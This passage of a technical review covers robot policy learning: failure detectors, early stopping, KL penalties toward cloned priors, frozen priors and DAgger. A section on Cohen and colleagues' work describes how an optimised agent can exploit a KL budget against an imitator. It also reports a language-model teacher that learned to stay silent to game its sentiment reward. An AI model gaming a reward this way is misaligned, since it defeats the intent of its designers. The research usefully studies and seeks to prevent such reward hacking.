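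In 16 simulation comparisons of nine methods' accuracy, logpZO was among the best three 11 times, random network distillation 10 times and the cluster distance 3 times. In 12 comparisons on a real two-armed robot, the counts were 9, 8 and 7. The learned scores had a clear advantage over the cluster distance in simulation but a much smaller one on the robot, where each setting had only about 50 test rollouts.

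Changed conditions caused more trouble than the choice of score. When a towel started out crumpled or had a new colour, thresholds calibrated under normal conditions sometimes flagged nearly every successful attempt as a failure. Xu and colleagues suggest that these successes were often slow or jerky. Calibrating on successes from the new conditions helped, but collecting them takes a long time when the robot rarely succeeds.

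To anticipate such changes, Rajaprakash and colleagues also added their altered scenes and instructions to the calibration data. On a real robot arm running one policy, using these scenes and instructions for both training and calibration raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms, from 0.41 to 0.54. Because most attempts failed, predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73, so the improvement over the earlier detector does not show that the new one is useful.

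Every policy update during training changes the conditions. A threshold calibrated on the cloned policy's successes loses its guarantee once the arm starts to succeed in other ways.

### ActProbe: reading failure from the planned actions

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the policy's planned actions, not the camera images. With action chunking, a policy plans $H$ actions, executes the first $s$, and then plans again. The last $H-s$ actions of the old plan therefore cover the same time steps as the first $H-s$ of the new one.

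ActProbe computes two numbers from these plans. The *temporal consistency error* is the mean squared difference between the two plans where they overlap. The *action chunk magnitude* is the size of the new plan, the square root of the sum of its squared actions.

Suppose the arm has one joint, plans four velocities at a time and executes two before replanning. The old plan was 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, and the new one is 0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2. The last two velocities of the old plan (0.2, 0.2) overlap with the first two of the new one (0.2, −0.2), so the consistency error is $(0+0.16)/2=0.08$. The magnitude is 0.4 for both plans. A policy that keeps reversing its plans therefore raises the consistency error without necessarily changing the magnitude. The magnitude rises when the policy suddenly attempts a large correction.

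A small recurrent network with about 24,000 adjustable weights receives the two numbers and the time elapsed, and carries a memory from step to step. A numerical encoding of the task description sets the initial state of this memory, so the same signal can mean different things in different tasks. The network outputs a probability of failure each time the policy makes a new plan. Its training data include successful and failed attempts, with every step of a failed attempt labelled as a failure, even those before anything went wrong.

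ActProbe keeps the highest probability so far and raises an alarm when that maximum passes a conformal threshold, with a default false-alarm rate of 15%. Unlike a DTW filter, it never compares the arm's path with a demonstration, so a confident push along a new route won't necessarily raise its score.

Huang and colleagues tested how well ActProbe separates failures from successes using only the first quarter of each attempt. They measured this by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so 50% is chance. The table shows their results averaged over five combinations of policy and simulated benchmark for tasks in the training data, and over four for new tasks.

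| Detector | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour in the policy's internal features | 66.8% | 53.5% |
| logpZO, fitted to actions | 68.8% | 60.9% |
| SAFE, best version on unseen tasks | 76.2% | 64.8% |
| ActProbe | 77.3% | 73.8% |

On seen tasks, ActProbe was only slightly better than SAFE on average, and worse in two of the five settings. Its main advantage was on unseen tasks, where the nearest-neighbour distance was close to chance on average but ranged from 42% to 70% across settings.

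The detectors also use different inputs, so learning may not explain the whole difference. Another baseline, STAC-Single, measures the disagreement between overlapping plans without training a network on failures. In the three unseen settings where it applies, it averaged 68.3%, compared with 63.8% for SAFE and 73.8% for ActProbe. Much of the benefit on new tasks therefore seems to come from using plans instead of internal features, which tend to mix the robot's behaviour with the appearance of the scene.

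On a real humanoid robot, ActProbe correctly classified 11 of 24 attempts at two new tasks. This was better than the other detectors, but coin flips would have averaged 12. Planned actions may also reveal little when the policy does not detect its own mistake. In the surgical experiments, the action-based signals missed every slipped needle.

### Ending doomed rollouts during training

ActProbe's most relevant test for online learning used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train GR00T, a pretrained robot policy. The only reward came at the end of a successful attempt. When ActProbe predicted with high confidence that an attempt would fail, the simulator ended it and started another. Training reached the baseline's final success rate with 2.9 times fewer environment steps.

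The test covered only one simulated task, with three runs per method. The baseline was also easy to improve on, because its default schedule left a simulator that finished early idle until the full length of an attempt had passed. The new schedule restarted immediately after a success as well as after a predicted failure, so the factor of 2.9 includes any benefit from quicker restarts, which require no detector. Huang and colleagues also tested immediate restarts without the detector, but they calculated the factor against the default schedule.

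Unlike the fixed detector in the earlier tests, this one was retrained from scratch at every PPO update, according to the paper's appendix, although the main text says that its applications needed no additional training. The training data were up to 400 recent attempts and 200 from the original policy, which ensured a supply of failures. After each update, the threshold moved to just above the 95th percentile of scores from recent successful attempts. The detector stopped no attempts during the first two updates, and the settings prevented it from stopping an attempt during the first ten of its 48 planning steps.

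Early stopping was relatively safe with the sparse reward because an attempt bound to fail would have received no reward anyway. With dense rewards, the termination problems described in the previous section would return.

Retraining lets the detector adapt as the policy improves, but its training data includes only completed attempts, not the ones it stopped. It could therefore keep stopping the same kind of attempt by mistake, as a fixed distance threshold could.

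*Divergent Paths* (2026), which trains language-model agents, has a safeguard against this. Its predictor ends an attempt when it predicts success or failure with high confidence, and the predicted outcome becomes the reward. In one configuration, a quarter of the attempts in each group must run to completion and receive their true reward.

A much simpler rule can also save time. *ActiveVLN* (2025), which trains agents to navigate from written instructions, stops attempts that run far longer than the expert's. The rule ended about 10% of attempts and reduced the average rollout time from 118.6 to 106.9 seconds. The ActProbe experiment included neither a length limit nor a distance threshold, so it is hard to tell how much of ActProbe's saving required a learned detector.

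### Similarity as a gate for a better check

A similarity score can also be used to choose which rollouts to inspect more closely. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLMeg, a method that needs no reward from the environment. It uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to judge whether the robot succeeded. Each judgement takes time and money, and most early attempts clearly fail.

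At the start of an attempt, a video generator adapted with three to five expert videos produces a video of the task succeeding from the robot's actual starting position. During the attempt, a small network compares each camera image with the later frames of this video. If no image reaches a similarity of 0.95, the attempt gets a success reward of zero without being checked by the vision-language model. Otherwise, the model receives the most similar image, the starting image and the final generated frame, and classifies the attempt as a success or failure. The learner also gets a reward for following the video, which helps it reach states worth checking.

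This design avoids some errors of a DTW filter. The gate checks only the end of the task, so a straight push can pass if its final image looks right. A missed grasp may also pass the gate, but the vision-language model can then reject it. When Liu and colleagues removed the vision-language model and kept only the reward for following the video, some attempts earned high rewards by copying the arm's motion without moving the object properly.

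The full method outperformed five other ways of using such models as rewards on 12 simulated tasks, and outperformed one of those five on three real tasks. It also did better than a version without the gate, while using fewer checks. However, that version always submitted the last image of the attempt, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from rejecting attempts and how much from choosing a clearer image.

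The choice of image matters because the model judged unfamiliar images poorly. In a test with a faucet, it recognised every success when the arm was close to its position in the expert frames, but only 20% of successes when the arm was far from it. The gate therefore keeps unreliable judgements from reaching the learner, but it also gives no success reward to a solution that never resembles the generated ending.

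### Learning from unfamiliar states instead of stopping

Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, use unfamiliar states as a signal to start learning. Their method, RAIL, begins with expert demonstrations and a much larger set of recordings of mixed quality. A *discriminator*, a network trained to tell the two sets apart, outputs a value $d$ between 0 and 1 for each state and action, with higher values for expert-like behaviour. The policy then clones all the data with weights of

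$$w=\frac{d}{1-d}$$

so an action with $d=0.8$ gets a weight of 4, and one with $d=0.2$ gets 0.25.

While the policy runs, RAIL estimates how likely each state is under the recorded data. If this estimate stays below a threshold for more than 20 steps, RAIL treats the robot's recent actions as additional recordings of mixed quality, then updates the discriminator and the policy. Shorter departures don't trigger an update, which gives the policy a chance to recover by itself.

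Yoon and Seo tested RAIL on four simulated robots with noise added to their state readings. At the highest noise level, its Walker2d policy scored 48.6 before any online updates, compared with 1.3 for plain cloning and 24.4 for Mehta and colleagues' stability penalty. RAIL's extra recordings probably explain much of this gap. During online learning, updating only in unfamiliar states worked better overall than updating all the time and reduced training time by about 54%.

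These results suggest that unfamiliar experience can be worth keeping, at least when the change is sensor noise. But the discriminator still rewards resemblance to the expert, and it has no task reward to indicate that a straight push is better than a curved one.

### A guarantee for policies that stop themselves

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies when a cloned policy should stop if the physics has changed. The learner has demonstrations with an expert's states and actions in the training environment, but only recordings of the same expert's states in the new one.

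For experts that act without randomness, the method starts with every candidate policy that agrees with all the demonstrations. It picks one to control the robot and a few others as *validators*. The robot continues while all the validators agree with the chosen action and stops at the first disagreement. Suppose the controlling policy would nudge a turned block from the left and a validator would nudge it from the right. Both fit the demonstrations, so the data cannot determine which is correct, and the robot stops. If all the validators would make the same push, it continues, however unfamiliar the state is. A distance filter cannot distinguish these cases because it measures only how far the state is from the demonstrations.

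A small set of validators is enough because of a symmetry similar to the one behind conformal calibration. If 24 validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same pool, each of the 25 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the chosen policy, so the challenger is strictly first at most 4% of the time. Goel and colleagues use game theory to extend this to every candidate in the pool, including the unknown expert.

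The method has two guarantees. It rarely stops in the training environment, and in the new environment it does nearly as well as the expert up to the point where it stops. With $n$ recordings from each environment and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, both the stopping rate and the extra cost, as a share of the highest possible cost, shrink roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{n}}$$

Halving them therefore takes about four times as much data. The horizon drops out under the same conditions as in Foster and colleagues' analysis.

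The theorem's constants are large. With a million candidates, 99% confidence and 100,000 recordings from each environment, it guarantees a stopping rate of at most about 6% and an extra cost of at most about 25% of the maximum. The earlier bound for unchanged physics was much tighter with far fewer demonstrations.

The main theorem also assumes that the expert is one of the candidates, and it doesn't limit how often the policy stops in the new environment. A robot that always stops immediately satisfies the second guarantee. Limiting how often the policy stops requires a limit on how much the physics has changed.

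Goel and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated lunar lander, using 30 recordings from each environment. The new environment added wind. The lander rarely stopped in calm air and stopped much more often in wind. The test used a version of the method for experts that act with some randomness, and it chose validators with a practical shortcut that the theorem does not cover. Both the theory and the test concern a policy with fixed weights, so they address execution drift but not training drift.

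### What a comparison with DTW would need

The closest substitutes for a DTW comparison are Xu and colleagues' cluster distance and the nearest-neighbour score in the ActProbe experiments. Unlike DTW, both ignore the order of events, so DTW might have done better. But it might have done worse on unseen tasks, which have no demonstrations to align with.

The training results are also hard to compare. Mohtasib and colleagues compared AWET's DTW filter with no filter, and Huang and colleagues compared ActProbe with no detector. The two studies used different policies, tasks, rewards and algorithms, so AWET's higher success rates and ActProbe's saving in steps do not show which method stops rollouts better.

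The two methods also need different data. ActProbe learned from 50 labelled attempts per task, including failures, in the main tests, and from at least 200 attempts during training. AWET's filter needs only the demonstrations, so it can start with the first rollout. A fixed distance may therefore be most useful early, before the learner has produced enough successes and failures to train a better detector.

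## Can the policy be held close instead of its rollouts being filtered?

A similarity filter chooses which rollouts the learner trains on, but it does not directly limit how far the policy moves when it learns from them. The main alternatives act on the policy itself, either by penalizing departures from the demonstrated actions or by freezing the cloned policy and learning only adjustments to it.

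### A price instead of a threshold

Language-model training made one version of this idea familiar. The model earns a reward for its answer and pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that imitation produced. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard objective, which for a single decision by the arm becomes

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,[Q(s,a)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\big]$$

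where $\pi_0$ is the prior policy and $\beta$ is the price of a unit of divergence. RIFT uses the same penalty, with stops in place of a task reward. The best policy under this objective has a simple form. It multiplies the prior probability of each action by $e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the prior policy chooses the expert's curved push 95% of the time and a straight push 5% of the time. The critic values the curved push at 0.7 and the straight one at 0.9.

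| Price $\beta$ | Share of straight pushes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 28% |
| 0.05 | 74% |
| 0.02 | 99.9% |

A filter either discards every rollout with a straight push or does nothing to favour the curve. With the penalty, the policy uses the straight push more often as the evidence for it improves. At $\beta=0.1$, raising the straight push's value from 0.9 to 1.1 would lift its share from 28% to 74%.

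The same flexibility is a weakness when the critic is wrong. Suppose the prior policy also shoves the block once in a thousand decisions, and the critic mistakenly assigns a shove a value of 2. At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy under the objective then shoves more than 99% of the time. A filter that recognised the shove would still remove it, whatever value the critic gave it. The penalty rules out an action completely only if the prior gives it a probability of exactly zero, which makes the divergence infinite.

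### Which states the penalty covers

A policy can also lose demonstrated behaviour when no reward favours departing from it. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the order in which the agent encounters the parts of a task. Early rollouts mostly cover the opening stages. Updates that improve those stages also change weights that later stages depend on, and the agent has no recent data from these later stages to correct the damage.

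They compared several remedies, including two losses that differ only in the states they cover:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_\theta}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big]$$

The loss on the left is a cloning loss on $\mathcal{B}$, a set of states saved from pretraining, and the loss on the right uses the states the learner visits now.

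In one test, a simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt from a wall and push another object around a wall, all in one attempt. The prior policy could do only the last two stages. Fine-tuning without protection performed almost the same as training from scratch. With the loss on saved states, the arm completed all four stages in 80% of attempts. The loss on visited states failed completely, because it trained the learner to copy the prior policy in the first two stages, which the prior policy had never learned.

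The ranking reversed in NetHack, a dungeon game, where the loss on visited states worked best. The prior policy, cloned from a strong bot, scored about 5,000 points and rarely left the first level. Fine-tuning with this loss raised the score above 10,000. Copying the prior policy helps in states where that policy already acts sensibly, so the choice of states matters as much as the strength of the penalty.

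A similarity filter cannot replace the loss on saved states, because it only removes data. If no early rollout gets the block past the half-way point, no accepted rollout does either, and the buffer holds nothing that would preserve the policy's behaviour in the second half of the push. AWET protected against this separately, with a cloning loss and batches of expert data.

These two losses also measure divergence in the opposite direction from the language-model penalty. If the prior policy always pushes along the curve, and the new one does so 90% of the time and pushes straight otherwise, the divergence from prior to new is 0.105, but the divergence from new to prior is infinite. Penalizing the divergence from prior to new mainly discourages the learner from dropping old actions, while penalizing the divergence from new to prior discourages it from adding new ones.

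### A weight that falls as the learner improves

A fixed penalty that protects the learner at the start may hold it back later. Haldar, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *Watch and Match*, proposed an early way to adjust it automatically. Their method, regularised optimal transport (ROT), clones the demonstrations and then practises with a reward based on the optimal-transport match between rollout and demonstration. It chooses the policy that maximises

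$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[Q(s,\pi(s))]-\alpha\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{expert}}\,\lVert a-\pi(s)\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the replay buffer and $\alpha$ is a fixed constant. The weight $\lambda$ is the share of sampled states in which the critic prefers the original cloned policy's action to the current policy's. If it prefers the cloned action in 192 of 256 states, $\lambda$ is 0.75. As the learner overtakes the clone, $\lambda$ falls and the cloning term fades.

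ROT succeeded in 90.1% of test attempts on 14 tasks with a real robot arm, compared with 36.1% for cloning alone. Each task had one human demonstration and an hour of practice. An adversarial imitation method with the same pretraining and adaptive weight reached 14.6%. The weight was therefore not enough by itself, and the reward also mattered a great deal. In simulation, the adaptive weight matched or beat a carefully tuned schedule that reduced $\lambda$ steadily to zero.

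The scheme relies on the critic to determine when the learner still needs the expert. If the critic overrates the learner's new actions, $\lambda$ falls and the cloning term weakens when it would be most useful.

### Why cloning one's own rollouts erases the demonstrations

All of these methods keep either the expert's data or a copy of the prior policy. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, the October 2026 study from the first section, a learner without the original data kept cloning its own rollouts and, as a result, lost the behaviour it had copied.

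IFQL, one of the algorithms in the study, shows how this narrows behaviour. A cloned model proposes 32 or 64 candidate actions in each state, and the arm executes the one the critic rates highest. Suppose the model proposes a straight push 5% of the time. With 32 candidates, at least one is straight in about 81% of decisions. But if the critic still underrates straight pushes, the arm rarely executes them, so few enter the buffer, and cloning the buffer makes the model less likely to propose them. If their probability falls to 0.1%, a straight push appears among the candidates in only about 3% of decisions, leaving few chances to correct the critic's estimate.

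Freezing the cloned model breaks this loop. The critic continues to learn which actions are good, while the menu of possible actions stays as it was after pretraining. One experiment varied when the cloning stopped during a million steps of practice:

| Cloning stops after | Arranging two cubes | Dribbling a ball with a four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 200,000 steps | 0.71 | 0.49 |
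| 500,000 steps | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 800,000 steps | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.19 |

The numbers are final success rates. Stopping immediately was best on both tasks, and stopping late still recovered part of the loss. Freezing also helped on average over 35 simulated tasks and three algorithms, with three runs per task. With 300 demonstrations by six people of varying skill, freezing prevented the collapse and performed as well as learners that had kept the original data.

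Several checks support this explanation. Neither resetting the optimiser nor varying the weight of the cloning loss between a tenth and ten times its usual value prevented the collapse. Starting the buffer with 25,000 steps from the pretrained policy did prevent a total collapse, as expected under this explanation, but freezing still worked much better.

Freezing works only if the prior contains several good options and the learner can still use them. When the researchers replaced IFQL's flexible model with a simple bell curve around one action, learning failed. FQL, another of the algorithms, trains a separate, faster policy $\mu$ alongside the frozen model $F$ by minimising

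$$-Q(s,\mu(s,z))+\alpha\,\lVert \mu(s,z)-F(s,z)\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is random noise that both networks turn into an action. In a separate experiment with FQL, success was 0.977 on the cube task and 0.303 on the ball task with this objective. It was zero on both without the second term, and zero on both when the cloning of rollouts continued. The never-stop results differ from those in the table, so the figures are comparable only within each experiment.

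A system that clones its accepted rollouts could start the same loop even with a similarity filter. The filter would keep the rollouts near the demonstrations, but it cannot restore an option that the learner has stopped trying. If all the accepted rollouts pass an obstacle on the left, cloning them will make the learner lose the demonstrated route on the right.

### Adjusting a frozen policy's output

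IFQL chooses among a frozen policy's proposals. Other methods change the proposals. In residual reinforcement learning, which *CANDO* (2026) traces from hand-designed controllers to cloned policies, the robot executes

$$a=a_0+\delta_\phi(s,a_0)$$

where the frozen policy supplies $a_0$ and practice trains only the correction $\delta_\phi$. Limiting the size of the correction keeps every action near the prior policy's, but the path can still wander. A sideways correction of one millimetre per step moves the gripper 20 centimetres in 200 steps.

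Another approach keeps a diffusion or flow policy fixed and uses reinforcement learning to replace the random noise it starts from with noise that leads to better actions. This tends to keep the result among actions the prior policy could have produced, so it works well for choosing between the left and right routes but poorly for adding a third. *RFS* (Su, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) learns both adjustments together, using the noise to explore broadly and the residual to refine locally. When the policy plans several actions at once, independent noise for each action gives the learner more numbers to control as the plan gets longer, so *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) steers a compact internal code instead.

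Another method, PEX, keeps a frozen policy alongside a new one and takes whichever policy's action the critic estimates to have the higher value. Su, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, included PEX in tests on twelve simulated tasks and found that existing fine-tuning methods were less effective than expected overall. Their starting data came from the learner's earlier practice instead of an expert, so the result is only weak evidence about learning from demonstrations.

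### Steering back instead of stopping

A stop tells the arm that it has strayed, but not how to return. Cideron, Tabanpour and colleagues (2023), in *Get Back Here*, use the distance to the nearest demonstrated state, $d_{\mathrm{NN}}$, to choose a way back. Their method, POIR, has a cloned policy and a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At every step:

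1. The planner imagines 4,000 short futures of five actions each. Each action is the cloned policy's choice plus random noise.
2. The world model predicts the states that each future would visit.
3. The planner scores each future by $-\sum_{h=1}^{5} d_{\mathrm{NN}}(\hat s_h)$, where $\hat s_h$ is the predicted state after $h$ actions.
4. The robot executes the first action of the best future and plans again.

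A future whose distances are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 scores −10, and one that stays 4 away for all five steps scores −20, so the robot starts to return to the demonstrated states. The score doesn't reward progress on the task, because waiting in a demonstrated state already earns the highest possible score. Progress has to come from the cloned policy, and when Cideron and colleagues removed that policy, the success rate was zero in every experiment.

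The POIR experiments used three simulated arm tasks with 200 human demonstrations each, and varied the arm's starting positions more than the demonstrations did. With moderate variation and no new data, POIR's success rate at placing a can in a bin was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than cloning's. After 500,000 steps of practice to improve the world model, the lead was about 50 points on two tasks at the highest level of variation. The cloned policy could not use those steps, so the larger lead reflects both planning and extra data. POIR also retried after a missed grasp, whereas the cloned policy continued as if it were holding the object.

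The planner must rely on its world model in unfamiliar states, where the model has the least data. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) found that even modest shifts away from the training data badly damaged planning. In its tests on pushing a T-shaped block, prediction error was also a poor predictor of which plans would fail. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, reject planned actions that would take the model outside its training data. This makes the plans more reliable, but it could also rule out the first steps back from a distant state.

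More recent planners do not require familiar states. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a value function on 200 rollouts per task, labelled only as successes or failures, to estimate how close the fixed policy is to finishing the task if it remains in control. When the estimate shows a loss of progress, a planner briefly takes over and searches for states from which the policy can succeed. On ten simulated tasks with altered starting positions, this raised the average success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%, and on a real arm it raised another policy's rate from 40% to 60%. The planner does not intervene in an unfamiliar state if the policy is likely to succeed from there, which removes one major source of false alarms in distance filters. Unlike POIR, however, the method needs examples of the policy's failures.

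*Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to robot policies that predict their own future observations. Its method compares what happens with what the policy predicted and turns a serious mismatch into a corrective instruction.

### Does closeness to an imitator guarantee the expert's restraint?

Most of these methods keep the policy close to a copy of the expert, because the expert is not available. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this substitution can defeat the purpose of a KL penalty when the penalty is meant to prevent the agent from exploiting a slightly wrong reward.

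Their first argument uses an example with only two outcomes. Suppose the expert never shoves the block. The demonstrations cannot prove this, so a cautious imitator gives a shove a probability of 1%. The divergence from expert to imitator is 0.01, which is excellent by the standard that cloning uses. If the learner then copies the imitator exactly, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the expert is infinite, because it sometimes shoves the block. Small divergences from two policies to a third therefore put no limit on the divergence between those two.

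The main theorem is about how much an agent can exploit this gap. The imitator in the theorem is an idealised Bayesian one. It considers every possible computer program that could be generating the expert's actions, gives a program of $\ell$ bits an initial weight of $2^{-\ell}$, and updates the weights as it observes the expert. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before, such as the first appearance of a red block. After $E$ happens, for any target below the best achievable value, some policy exceeds that target while its total divergence from the imitator, over all remaining steps, is below

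$$\Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\xi)+d\ \text{ bits}$$

Here $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $x$, $U$ is the reward function, and $v\xi$ is the target value multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant $d$ covers a small amount of extra code.

The proof pairs each candidate program with a copy that behaves identically until $E$ happens, then pursues the reward. The switch adds at most $\Delta$ bits to the program, so the copy starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. Demonstrations recorded before $E$ cannot change that ratio, because both programs predicted them equally well. When $E$ happens, the copies together therefore hold at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of the imitator's posterior weight. The imitator then gives any behaviour of the reward-pursuing policy at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the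 policy itself gives it, which limits the divergence to $\Delta$ bits.

If $\Delta$ is 20, the twins' share is about one in a million. A budget of 20 bits is then enough for reward-seeking, whether it lasts for the next ten steps or the next ten million. Averaged over a thousand steps, 20 bits is 0.02 bits per step, which could easily look negligible. The agent can also save its budget by imitating the expert until $E$ occurs.

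More demonstrations help only a little. They make simple unprecedented events rarer, which raises $K(E)$, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They do not conclude that another distance would be better. *Total variation distance* measures the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. With this distance, only the actions with the highest estimated value gain probability, even if the designer has a perfect copy of the expert. KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

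The theorem depends on strong assumptions, including an ideal imitator that no computer can run and that is very unlike a small network that outputs one action with some noise. The theorem also proves only that a reward-seeking policy exists within the budget, not that training will find it. Whether such a policy does harm depends on how badly the reward is wrong.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument by training a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. Its reward was how positive the student's replies were, as scored by another model. The imitator was Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, which also wrote the student's replies.

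They first tried the usual fixed penalty per unit of divergence. A lower penalty stopped restraining the agent once it had found a high-reward strategy, and with a higher one the agent never began to learn. They therefore built a network whose total divergence could not exceed a set limit over each conversation of 256 *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The limit was either 10 or 20 *nats*, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

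The agent with 20 nats learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the agent's silence left room for many such replies. The first few empty messages used most of the budget. After that, the imitator predicted more silence, so continuing used very little. The agent with 10 nats used the same strategy with moderate success.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts without seeing the reward. It preferred the original model to the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of pairs and to the 10-nat agent in 84.7%. Doubling the length of the conversations without raising the total budget made empty messages more common for the 20-nat agent but left their frequency about the same for the 10-nat agent.

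Cohen and colleagues infer that the agents had moved further from real people than from the imitator. Always adopting a behaviour that the imitator produces once in 22,000 conversations uses about 10 nats of the KL budget, and they doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would answer a shy student with repeated silence. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. The experiment had three runs with the larger budget and four with the smaller, one of which they discarded because the agent had earned much less reward. It shows that a strongly optimised agent can exploit a small budget, but is weaker evidence of how often ordinary training would produce such an agent. They acknowledge that it also leaves part of the theory untested, because the high reward for silence was not what made silence simple.

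### An imitator that asks for help

Their remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its plausible models of the expert. Suppose there are three such models:

| | Push | Wait | Shove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Model C | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Lowest | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0 |

The lowest values add up to 0.75, so with the remaining probability of 0.25 the imitator asks the expert what to do. If one of the models is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the expert would. Any policy within a given divergence of this imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the expert. In the example, model A gives shoving zero probability, so a policy with a finite divergence budget can't shove either. Goel and colleagues' validators, which stop a robot when plausible policies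 disagree, use a similar idea.

The agent should ask fewer questions over time, since the sum of the cubes of the help probabilities is finite. But the exact method, like the Bayesian imitator, is impossible to compute. A group of separately trained networks might approximate it, though Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the networks might miss the same possibility. No later work appears to have tested the full proposal.

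In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan stops working when people want a system to do something they could not do themselves. Another argued that rewards may generalise further than behaviour, because a person can recognise that a game of chess has been won, or malaria cured, without being able to imagine taking each step. Cohen and colleagues accept a version of this limitation, since they expect their method to restrict how far a system can surpass its demonstrators.

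A 2024 paper says that all leading language models are trained with a KL penalty, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training leaves it out. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) regards the penalty as a last resort, because it limits the damage from a wrong reward without correcting the reward.

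### What carries over to a distance filter

The theorem does not apply to a DTW filter. Its proof relies on an imitator that gives some probability to any behaviour it cannot rule out, so that an unprecedented event loosens the constraint. A distance threshold is usually too strict instead, rejecting new starting positions and routes whether or not they are harmful. However, it can miss events that the distance does not measure. If the filter tracks only the gripper and the block, a hand reaching onto the table does not change the score.

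The two-outcome example does carry over. Recordings show what the expert did, but not what they would refuse to do. An expert may always avoid touching a glass beside the demonstrated path, yet a rollout that knocks it over can be just two centimetres from a perfect push. More recordings of the same push would not reveal why the expert avoids the glass.

DTW also has a problem much like the silent teacher's, but for a different reason. An arm can wait at a demonstrated position without increasing its DTW distance, as the stalled pushes showed earlier. Dividing the total distance by the length of the rollout makes this worse, because each extra step of waiting lowers the average.

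## Can expert data be made to cover where the learner goes?

When a robot arm knocks the block slightly askew, it reaches a state that the demonstrations don't cover. A similarity filter removes the rollout. Another option is to ask the expert what to do in that state and train on the answer. The best-known method of this kind is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), developed by Ross and colleagues.

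### How DAgger works

1. The expert records demonstrations, and the learner clones them.
2. The learner makes new rollouts with its current policy.
3. For each state in those rollouts, the expert names the action it would have taken.
4. The computer adds these pairs of state and action to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole pool.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineer keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

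The learner's actions move the arm in step 2, but only the expert's answers become training labels. If the arm turns the block, the pool gains an example of a turned block paired with the push that would straighten it. Early policies may also reach states that a better policy would never visit. Ross and colleagues therefore let the expert control some of the steps in early rounds, though giving the learner full control after the first round often worked best in practice.

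The linear bound from earlier, an extra cost of at most $uT\epsilon$, explains why this helps. The term $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound comes from comparing attempts in which the learner controls the first $t$ steps and the expert controls the rest. Raising $t$ by one gives the learner one more step, which adds at most $u$ times the chance that the learner's action differs from the expert's in the states it has reached. Raising $t$ from 0 to $T$ therefore adds at most $uT\epsilon$.

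The error rate $\epsilon$ in this bound is the one in the learner's own states, which is where DAgger collects its data. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the error of policy $\pi$ on the states that round $i$'s policy, $\pi_i$, visited. Retraining on the whole pool is a *no-regret* procedure if the loss is strongly convex, which means that

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\min_\pi\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)+\gamma_N$$

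where $\gamma_N$ shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds $N$ grows. The left side averages each policy's error in its own states. The minimum on the right is the error of the best single policy on the pooled states. At least one of the $N$ policies must do as well as their average, so the right side also limits that policy's error in its own states.

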